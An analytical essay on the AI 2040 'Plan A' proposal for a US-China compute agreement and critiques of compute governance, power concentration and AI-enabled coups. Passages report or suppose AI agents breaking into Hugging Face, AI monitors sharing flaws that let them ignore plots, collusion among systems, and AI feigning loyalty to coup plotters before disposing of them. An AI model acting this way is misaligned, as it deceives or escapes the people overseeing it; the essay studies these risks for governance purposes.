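Some of MIRI's critics favour a rival proposal called Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). The forecasters Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Developers then build more capable AI slowly and in public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

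The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended either in human extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A tries to avoid both, so it aims to increase the number of frontier developers, which none of the measures described so far does. The authors recommend the plan but do not predict it. They put the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

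### Moving chips to audited data centres

Plan A begins much like MIRI's halt. Both countries declare their data centres, and the whole world stops training new models while negotiators work out lasting rules. Chip factories, buyers and data centres have to register with their governments and accept inspections, and buyers need permission to resell.

Inspectors would trace any chips outside the big data centres through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. This would find an expected 98.5% of all chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who also wrote some of the plan's text.

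The two governments then move the chips to licensed, heavily guarded data centres called whitesites. Each country sends auditors to the other's sites to check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Sites that train models must publish basic facts, such as the size of each training run, and prove that they are running the code they declared. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours estimates less than $10 billion for the initial hardware and an extra 0.1 to 1% on the cost of each new data centre.

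The US and Chinese governments could each halt the work at the other's sites, at first with crude switches. Later, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, each country's chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other country.

The two countries would also build their new data centres within each other's reach. America's would go in Mongolia and China's in Canada, with payments to both hosts. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips before they were captured. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. This "mutually assured compute destruction" is meant to return both countries to roughly where they stood before the deal.

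### A ceiling that rises for everyone

Training resumes in the early 2030s. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build and sell models, but no model may exceed a capability ceiling. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Developers then run vast numbers of these systems on alignment research. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

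The authors take a complete halt seriously but expect it to break down within about a decade. Alexander points to the START nuclear treaties, which lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Hidden projects would also have more time to make progress during a long halt. The plan is therefore to finish the dangerous part of the work while the agreement still holds.

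Developers would reach each new ceiling mostly by using more compute. Davidson calculates from the plan's figures that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. Better algorithms could also raise capabilities, but unlike data centres, they could be copied by anyone with hidden chips.

### How the plan produces near-equal developers

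Under a rule called "total research transparency", companies would have to publish how they train their models, including the design, the methods and the values they try to instil. A company with enough chips could then reproduce a competitor's model. The governments could also spot dangerous techniques and agree to ban them. Data centres that serve customers would stay private.

The rule does not cover the weights. From 2030 the United States and China would stop companies from releasing new open-weight models, though they would not search for old ones. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors' reasons, which are that terrorists might use an open-weight model to design a biological weapon and that a hidden project could use one to automate its research. In the authors' default forecast, only two months separate AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence.

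Other countries would receive compute, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth from AI in return for following the rules. They would have little say in what the rules are. Alexander calls these countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". By Davidson's figures, the American share of compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%.

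These shares matter because the ceiling gives smaller companies time to catch up. Suppose the leading company needs three months to train a model at the ceiling. A company with a quarter of the compute, using the same published methods, needs twelve. In an open race, the leader would spend the other nine months training a better model. Under Plan A, the leader has to wait until the ceiling rises, and if governments raise it once a year, the smaller company will have caught up by the next increase.

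According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan projects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least 25% as much compute as the leader. With exactly ten, the leader could hold at most 31% of their combined compute (1 ÷ 3.25). That is far from a monopoly, but two companies at the ceiling might still have equally capable models while one could run four times as many copies.

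If all this worked, a takeover by one dominant system or a power grab by one company's leaders would be much less likely, because no developer could get far ahead and several others would have the means to resist.

### What the missing 1.5% could do

Suppose, for illustration, that a country held 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors found 98.5% of them. The remaining 150,000 chips could perform

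150,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

in 100 days. That is about what Grok 4 needed, so a government that hid 1.5% of its chips could secretly train a model on the scale of the largest in 2025.

Plan A's own supplement on covert efforts allows for a bigger project. The supplement, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a Chinese project that starts hiding chips a year before the deal. It gives an 80% chance that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting clear evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. One of the plan's authors notes that this figure does not account for the chance of later discovery.

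These are shares of the world's compute, and the same amount can be a much larger share of one country's compute. If China had 8% of the world's compute, hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding more than a sixth of its own. So the supplement's estimate does not support Alexander's claim that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in whitesites.

Past smuggling is also a reason to doubt that inspectors would find 98.5% of the world's AI compute, as Plan A expects. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. That was about 3% of AI compute sold worldwide, or twice what Plan A expects to miss. Those chips will matter less by 2029, when the world should have many more. But if smuggling grew as fast as the total, inspectors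 would have to find at least half of the smuggled chips to reach 98.5%.

Alexander reports that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage because it would have far less compute than everyone else. That is plausible if training compute is the main constraint. In 100 days, 1.5 million chips could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. If frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year from the size of Grok 4's, the largest in 2029 would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, sixty times as much.

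But the hidden project could also read everyone's published research. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the project could match the 2029 frontier in a little under four years. Its model would then be close to starting an intelligence explosion, and it would have enough chips to run between 3 million and 30 million copies of a model with 10^12 active parameters. So the decade depends on algorithms improving much more slowly than they do now. The authors say their team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

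Consumer devices are a smaller worry. Plan A estimates that one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and a government could conceal 150,000 chips far more easily than a project of that size. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the share would fall to between 0.2% and 0.4% after three years, which is still millions of devices. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double, the plan would cap it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they could not train AI.

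### Many developers with similar models

Ten companies that follow the same published methods may build models with the same hidden flaws. This matters because, under Plan A, AI systems from different companies and countries would monitor all of one another's actions and report anything suspicious to people.

Suppose each watcher has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it ignore a plot. If the flaws are independent, all three watchers fail only once in a thousand cases. If the flaw comes from a training method they share, all three fail 10% of the time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that about a tenth of a large population of AI systems would be friendly has the same weakness, because systems trained with a common method might all be friendly or all be unfriendly.

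The plan calls for "independently trained" watchers, but separate training runs do not guarantee different flaws if the companies use the same methods. Publishing the methods does let outside researchers examine them, and they may notice a flaw that one company would have missed. Governments could also require some watchers to use a different design, even if it cost more. Under the plan, adversarial teams would also test the safeguards constantly, and researchers would deliberately build misaligned systems to see whether they could escape.

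Collusion would be easier to contain inside whitesites than it is now. A site's external connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. Agents at a whitesite would have fewer ways out than the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, though they would still need to exchange messages to do useful work. If systems from several developers began acting together, the two governments could together halt nearly all the world's chips.

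The authors would also try to make deals with misaligned systems, rewarding them for cooperation. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* asks why people should expect an AI system in 2035 to keep its word, since reliable AI lie detectors don't arrive in the scenario until 2037. The authors don't consider any of these safeguards certain to work. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

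The ceiling should give companies less reason to skip safety tests, because they could not turn the time saved into a much better model. For the same reason, Alexander expects companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable. But the ceiling limits what a model can do, not how much authority its users give it. Companies at the ceiling would still compete to sell cheap agents that needed little supervision. Each country would regulate its own companies, and some regulators would be more lenient than others. Because the data centres that serve customers would be private, outsiders would not learn how many decisions a bank had handed to its agents.

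The plan does not try to stop AI from taking people's jobs. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Governments pay everyone a yearly dividend linked to the amount of compute. The dividend is $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Governments also use tradable compute permits to limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

These payments would keep people comfortable but would not by themselves give them influence. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Kokotajlo worries that governments that no longer need people's work will care less about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Alexander answers that legislatures can use the power they have at each stage to write rules that preserve it at the next, and that a slower transition gives them time to do so. Trustworthy AI advisers would also help voters understand their choices.

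That is better than having no time. Still, it replaces an economic reason to listen to citizens with a legal one that a later government could weaken. If people changed their minds in 2037, halting the chips would stop most of the economy. So Plan A protects people much better against a sudden distributed takeover than against a gradual one.

### An algorithm that makes the ceiling irrelevant

A ceiling enforced through large data centres works only if dangerous AI needs them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan predicted that researchers would discover and publish a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A would ban companies from using such a method, but would already have required them to publish it. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the publication of advanced AI research, as they restrict research on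 nuclear weapons.

Another participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress works only at large scale, so a small project could not make much use of it. Even if that is right for ordinary progress, a single advance that works at small scale could defeat the ceiling.

Kokotajlo replied that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support. A supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, compares full publication with publishing redacted research, keeping algorithms secret and stopping new training altogether. It prefers full publication mainly because outsiders could then check developers' arguments for safety, though it accepts that algorithms will probably leak to covert projects.

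Under the commenter's proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would sit in each other's laboratories, so even if the efficient method were kept secret from everyone else, both governments would learn of it. Each could then secretly run it on a few chips. The commenter conceded that this would still be very bad news, but thought it better than letting everyone have the method.

Publishing results seems the better choice while progress comes in small steps that require enormous clusters, but it would be a terrible choice for a large advance that didn't require one. Inspectors from several countries could review each result before publication, which might catch some of these advances. The delay would also give the inspectors' governments a head start, and companies outside those countries would be slower to catch up.

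### Adopting only half the plan

Alexander worries that governments will adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power without the parts that spread it. A government could ban new open-weight models without making companies publish their algorithms. Smaller developers would then lose the free models they build on and get nothing in return. A government could also undo some of the spread of power by ordering foreign companies to block users in its country. Alexander says foreign companies always comply when the United States demands this.

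Politics makes a partial version of the plan more likely. The authors expect the leading AI companies to strongly oppose the full plan because they have the most to lose from publishing their methods and letting others catch up. Those companies would have much less reason to oppose a ban on free competing models.

China's interests might protect some of the diffusion. China would have little reason to accept American inspectors in its data centres if it stayed far behind, so it would need access to algorithms and compute as part of any deal it signed. But China's bargaining would not help a small American company or a country without bargaining power. A law could protect them better by delaying the ban on open weights until the publication rule and the compute shares were in force.

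The United States may also be unwilling to accept China's terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification does not settle who keeps the lead. The concessions that would attract China are the ones most likely to make Washington reject the deal, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One possible rule would require developers to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Kokotajlo expects US regulation to slow both countries, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones. This approach would be easier to start than a treaty, but it would not spread compute or algorithms until later steps followed.

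### If the deal breaks down

Davidson's main objection is that Plan A holds back software while the world builds ten thousand times as much compute. If the deal then collapsed, developers could use all that compute to automate AI research. Davidson cites the authors' estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. After two tenfold increases, in 2033, it would be 5² = 25 times as fast. After four, in 2040, it would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

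More companies would also be able to start one, and they would have a public library of banned techniques ready to use. A single defector might build a superintelligence within a week, and fear of that could persuade others to defect first. The arrangements that spread AI under the deal would therefore make a collapse of the deal more dangerous.

The plan's answer to a violation is mutually assured compute destruction, but Davidson doubts that it would work. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, which could be too long. The defector might have disabled the switches on its chips and sent troops to defend its data centres. A third power complicates the plan further. If some European data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the ones within China's reach.

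Davidson worries most that leaders would choose not to destroy anything. Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack because the victim would strike back, but here China would have to attack American data centres knowing that the United States would then destroy China's. Both countries would also have to destroy new chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the defector could quickly rebuild. After the destruction, China might also be further behind, with a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half, because each country would keep chips in storage in proportion to its compute before the deal.

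How serious this is depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion was coming anyway and would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster would add little danger. But Whitfill and Wu found that a shortage of compute for experiments might prevent such an explosion. In that case, Plan A could create the danger by supplying the missing compute.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious threat, verification is reliable and the destruction would actually happen. Davidson would instead start by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. If that proved too dangerous, governments could allow more chips later, but it would be very hard to persuade anyone to destroy data centres already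 in use.

That order seems safer if the agreement might fail suddenly. Its drawbacks are that software progress leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and that more efficient models may reason in ways people cannot read. Limiting the total number of chips would also slow the spread of AI agents through the economy, which Plan A's ceiling does not do. But it would leave fewer new chips to share with other countries, so the ten near-equal companies would probably never appear unless the present owners gave some chips up.

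## Whether controlling compute concentrates power

Davidson objects to Plan A because of what would happen if the agreement collapsed. Other critics worry more about lasting controls on compute, because whoever ran them could decide which companies may build advanced AI, and on what terms. How much power this would add depends partly on how concentrated compute already is.

### The present concentration of compute

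Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Anthropic now also rents from SpaceX, so about half a dozen suppliers, acting together, could cut off two of the three developers that use the most compute.

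The wider cloud market is less concentrated. Its three largest companies held 61% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 62% a year earlier, according to Synergy Research figures reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time, so newcomers can still get in. Chipmaking is far more concentrated. TSMC had 72.5% of the market for making chips to other companies' designs in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

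One way to compare these markets is to ask how many equal-sized companies would be just as concentrated. If the companies have shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the answer is

*N* = 1 ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

Five companies with 20% each give *N* = 5. If one of the five had 96% and the others 1% each, *N* would be about 1.1.

| Market | Largest shares | *N* |
|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | 1.9 |
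| Cloud services, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 7 |
| Compute used by the five leading developers, end of 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16%, SpaceXAI 10% | 4.5 |

The first two rows cover all chips and all cloud services, while the last covers only five developers. Even so, chipmaking is clearly so concentrated already that controls could hardly make it much more so. Developers are fairly evenly matched, and controls could easily reduce the competition among them.

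A government with authority over all the suppliers could also cut a developer off from compute, at least in that country, which no supplier could do alone. If Amazon turned Anthropic away, Anthropic could rent more from Google. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that compute providers did not seem to use their position for political ends.

### Four routes to concentration

Compute controls could concentrate power by imposing fixed compliance costs, making compute scarce, gathering chips in fewer places, or creating discretion over who may use compute. Some of these effects would reduce the number of developers, while others would mainly strengthen a government.

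Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small companies. They can drive a developer out of business or lead it to stay below a threshold, but they give the regulator little power, because a company that pays them and follows the rules can keep operating. For frontier developers, they are still small compared with the cost of training a model, though a duty to protect data centres against foreign spies could raise them considerably.

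A cap that holds the supply of chips below demand can both reduce the number of developers and empower the government, which has to decide how to allocate the chips. Suppose a government limited frontier developers to 6 million H100-equivalents in total, about what the five leaders used at the end of 2025. If it divided them according to past use, OpenAI would keep 28% and a new company would get nothing. An auction would favour whoever had the most money. Ten equal shares would give each developer 600,000, roughly what SpaceXAI had, but OpenAI would lose two-thirds of its compute. A cap could therefore raise or lower the number of developers depending on how it was divided, and developers would lobby hard over the method. A limit on the size of each training run would avoid this, because one company's run would not use up anyone else's allowance.

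Moving chips into a few monitored sites, as the MIRI draft would, could leave every developer in business but would strengthen the state that hosts the sites, which could seize them. It would also give site operators some power over companies that now run their own clusters and would become tenants.

A regulator gains the most power from discretion over who may compute. Officials have little room for favouritism if the law grants a licence to anyone who passes a published test, but a lot if they can refuse one in the national interest. They may never need to refuse one, because a developer whose licence comes up for renewal every year already has a reason not to criticise the government or turn down a military contract. Developers could all become more obedient even if their number stayed the same.

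### The case against draconian measures

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, David Schneider-Joseph argues that the harm from slowing AI depends on how governments do it. Advocates often present a choice between a large risk of catastrophe and a delay that hardly matters in the long run, but some proposals would control the whole world's supply of compute. Because compute matters so much and the controls would have to be severe, the people in charge would have great power, which they might use to make their rule permanent. Schneider-Joseph thinks this is especially likely while democracies are weakening. The result could be worse than human extinction, because it could involve enormous suffering with no prospect of escape.

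The argument rests on a comparison of risks. Let *p* be the amount by which controls reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, *q* the amount by which they raise the chance of permanent tyranny, and *w* how bad that tyranny would be relative to extinction. Leaving other costs aside, the controls are worth having only if

*p* > *w* × *q*.

If compute controls cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and raised the risk of tyranny by 4, they would be worth having as long as *w*, the badness of tyranny relative to catastrophe, was below 2.5. Schneider-Joseph gives no estimates, but thinks severe controls would probably create more risk than they removed.

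Supporters of controls often point out that governments already restrict uranium without becoming tyrannies. Schneider-Joseph replies that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can make sure that a power station uses its uranium only to generate electricity, without watching the homes and factories that use the electricity. AI chips are more like the electricity than the uranium, because people use them directly for many legitimate purposes. Schneider-Joseph helped lead the technical advice to the US government on chip export controls. He spent many months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses of chips while preserving nearly everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

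The objection seems right about uses, but some controls do not require knowing the use. A meter can count the operations in a training run without revealing what the model is for, and the MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. The objection becomes much stronger if governments also have to control inference, as they might have to if they halted training today. Inspectors would then have to distinguish agents that approve loans from agents that improve AI. Schneider-Joseph himself considers some export controls and know-your-customer rules justifiable, so the dispute is about how severe the controls should be.

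### Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines

Scott Alexander defended Plan A against similar complaints in a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, though he was answering the plan's critics in general, not Schneider-Joseph. He compares its chip rules to American rules on potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories that make these medicines must register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies face similar requirements, and must also prove that they are secure and record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Doctors and patients face extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but most other people are unaffected. Alexander expects chips to be easier to regulate because fewer, larger companies make them.

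He guesses that the plan would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how annoying its regulations are. He first guessed the 75th percentile, but a chip expert he consulted suggested the 95th. He notes that the January 2026 rule on chip sales already requires checks on buyers' customers, proof of physical security and performance tests by an outside laboratory. As far as he knows, none of the people who warned that Plan A would end human freedom objected to that rule. The plan would reduce surveillance in one respect, by stopping companies from keeping records of consumers' conversations with AI.

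Alexander concedes that the plan has drawbacks, including the ban on new open-weight models and a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware. But he thinks critics ignore what happens without a plan. If one company won the race, it might collect most of the income that now goes to human workers, and then either merge with its government or fight it for control. In terms of the comparison above, he is arguing that *q* is small and possibly negative.

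The medicine comparison answers the claim that registration and inspection lead to a police state, but not Schneider-Joseph's point about the importance of the resource. An official who controls the supply of Xanax can make many patients miserable, but cannot use that control to decide elections or win wars. Drug regulators also cannot disable pills that people have already bought, whereas under Plan A the American and Chinese governments could stop chips already in use. A shortage of compute could also determine which developers survive.

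Alexander's main assurance is that the rules themselves are ordinary, but that is reassuring only if the government follows them. A less scrupulous government could inherit the registry, the guarded sites and the off-switches, and then change the rules. Alexander does worry that politicians will adopt only the parts of the plan that concentrate power, so his estimate of the plan's drawbacks seems to apply only if the plan is adopted faithfully.

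### Why collective restraint tends to centralise

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2026) in a personal capacity. He argues that anyone who rules out slowing AI down is in effect planning to die in any realistic scenario where humanity survives only by slowing down. But he also says that concentrating power is the most salient way restraint could do more harm than good.

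Whether a slowdown concentrates power depends largely on how it happens. A company can slow down by itself, perhaps by using its lead over rivals to do safety research, without anyone being given power over anyone else. But its lead may be short. Slowing everyone down requires some way to make the others comply.

Carlsmith is not very worried that controlling compute within one country would concentrate power. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and several companies still compete to make them. Similarly, an AI developer could submit a detailed safety case, including trade secrets, to a neutral agency that decides whether it may proceed. The agency would keep the secrets from rivals and would not control the resulting AI.

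Hostile countries have no neutral agency to approve their AI models. If an international body had to approve the next American model, and some of the body's staff were Chinese or secretly worked for China, the United States would expect its algorithms to leak, perhaps to a hidden project. The countries could avoid this by sharing all their research from the start, but that tends towards one joint project. Or one country or alliance could become strong enough to impose its rules on the rest. Both solutions bring the power to approve AI closer to the power to use it. A complete halt would avoid the problem because there would be nothing to approve, but Carlsmith thinks it is important to let safe development continue.

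The length of the slowdown matters too. If the leaders paused and algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith assumes, a rogue project with 10% of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. To extend the pause beyond that, governments would have to restrict research as well as chips. Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require much scarier than compute governance, because research doesn't need conspicuous buildings. He thinks controls on compute could probably buy at least a few years without that surveillance.

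How strongly an agreement must be enforced also depends on what each country wants. Carlsmith gives an example in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have a reason to rush too. But if it holds back, rushing would raise the risk by 40 percentage points, so you would probably hold back as well. Two governments that saw the risks this way would need reassurance more than punishment, and could manage with a weaker enforcement body. A weaker body would not be enough if one government did not believe in the danger, since that government would rush whatever the other did.

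Carlsmith thinks a delay of a few years is easy to justify, leaving aside its effects on power. It would need to cut the risk from AI by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to outweigh the deaths and other catastrophes that safe superintelligence might have prevented in the meantime. So a short delay could still be justified even if it modestly increased the risk of tyranny. The case for a delay of several decades is weaker, because each extra year probably makes less difference to safety and the controls have to become more intrusive.

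### How exclusive access could lead to a power grab

A dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently capable AI would remove this check. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could also have its systems build a hidden loyalty into later ones, and that loyalty might eventually spread to military robots.

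Exclusive access to the most capable AI makes both easier and opens other paths to power. Such access could begin innocently, if executives or officials restricted a powerful model to a handful of people for security reasons. Those people could have it design weapons without human engineers who might alert the public. They could also use it to hack into a country's autonomous weapons or find weaknesses in the constitution. They would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. A model that could detect hidden loyalties could also conceal them, and nobody outside the group would have one as good.

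Controls on compute could create such access by giving one supervised project the only licence to train frontier models, or by cutting off every developer except a favoured one. Ordinary compliance costs would be much less likely to do so. Forethought thinks a coup is significantly more likely if there is only one frontier project, and advises governments to avoid centralising development unless this is needed to reduce other risks.

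More developers also mean more people who might attempt a coup. If there are *n* projects, each with a small chance *a* that its leaders try to seize power and a chance *s* that an attempt succeeds, the total risk is roughly *n* × *a* × *s*. Suppose *a* is 5% and a single project's attempt has a 60% chance of success, for a total risk of 3%. Ten projects would be safer only if each attempt's chance of success were below 6%. That is plausible if the other nine have most of the compute and are willing to resist, but less so if one project has pulled far ahead. Ten developers also offer little protection against a head of state who can give orders to all of them.

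A power grab could also turn into a takeover by AI. Forethought points out that the plotters might rely on AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal. If the coup succeeded, those systems could then dispose of the plotters. This scenario and the others involve capabilities well beyond those of early 2025, and no AI-enabled coup has happened. But controls built now might still be in place when such capabilities arrive.

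### Whether fewer projects would be safer

The argument for having fewer projects is that safety may depend on the least careful one. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all of them are is 77% for five developers (0.95^5) and 8% for fifty (0.95^50). Each extra project also adds a set of model weights to protect from theft. With fewer competitors, the leader is more likely to have time for safety, and researchers can share what they learn about a dangerous model without helping a rival build one.

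By this reasoning, a single project would be best, with a 95% chance of being careful. But if it turned out to be careless, no competitor would have a comparable model to help it notice or respond to the problem, and the project's own leaders might prefer not to hear about it. An American monopoly also would not end the race with China, one of the main reasons developers give for hurrying.

A domestic regulator can provide much of the coordination without reducing the number of companies. If every company has to pass the same safety review before it trains a larger model, a careful one loses less by waiting. This works less well for fifty companies than for five, because the regulator needs enough experts to examine them all. So the coordination argument is a reason to limit how many companies work at the frontier, but a poor reason to have only one.

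### Guardrails and guaranteed access

Sastry and colleagues propose several guardrails for compute governance. Governments should exclude consumer hardware as far as possible, protect privacy, and use compute controls mainly for risks they have to stop in advance. They should regularly review which technologies they control and attach substantive limits and fair procedures to every control. Those procedures would presumably include written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal. Governments should also use the compute they can govern to defend against the compute they can't, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before someone can use a freely available model to exploit them.

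These guardrails would help against excessive costs and careless regulators, but they are weaker against a government that wants to abuse its powers, because it may be able to repeal them. Off-switches built into millions of chips would take years to remove, so they could still be in place after a vote had repealed the privacy rules. This is a reason to be more cautious about controls built into hardware than about reporting requirements.

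Applying compute controls only to the largest training runs is a good protection against concentrated power while it lasts, because the controls affect few companies and give officials little information about anyone else. But as algorithms improve, the government will face pressure to lower the threshold. Legislators could require a new vote before the controls are extended to smaller clusters or to inference, so that officials could not broaden them on their own.

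Dividing authority can prevent one person or agency from misusing it. Besides splitting the keys that license chips, a country could have separate bodies approve models, allocate compute and investigate violations. Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Sastry and colleagues warn that a veto over training runs gives each holder great power. A holder could block a useful medical model to win an unrelated concession, so vetoes are safer for emergencies than for routine approvals.

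Carlsmith suggests independent oversight bodies, transparency and sunset clauses, under which controls lapse unless lawmakers renew them. With on-chip licences, however, letting the law expire could shut down every data centre, and the lawmakers who refused to renew it would be blamed. To avoid this, the last licence issued under the law would have to unlock the chips permanently.

None of these measures gives small developers access to chips, but a government could do so by reserving a share of compute for universities, new companies and public-interest projects, or by requiring large cloud companies to serve them on the same terms as their own laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. Reserving 5% of them would have set aside 800,000, more than SpaceXAI was using.

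If 100 recipients shared those chips equally, each would have 8,000, enough to perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That would support serious safety research, but it is only about an eighteenth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If four recipients shared them, each could exceed Grok 4's training compute in the same time. The chips could therefore support either many independent researchers who can check the leading developers' claims or a few new competitors who might be able to resist those developers.

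Officials would still have to choose the recipients, and they could reward their friends. A lottery among qualified applicants would limit that power, as would multi-year grants that officials could revoke only for a proven violation. Sharing access to finished models would take far fewer chips. Forethought recommends giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems, which would let a legislature or an outside auditor use the same AI as the executive branch. But these groups would depend on the developer for continued access, and a developer planning a coup could cut them off first.
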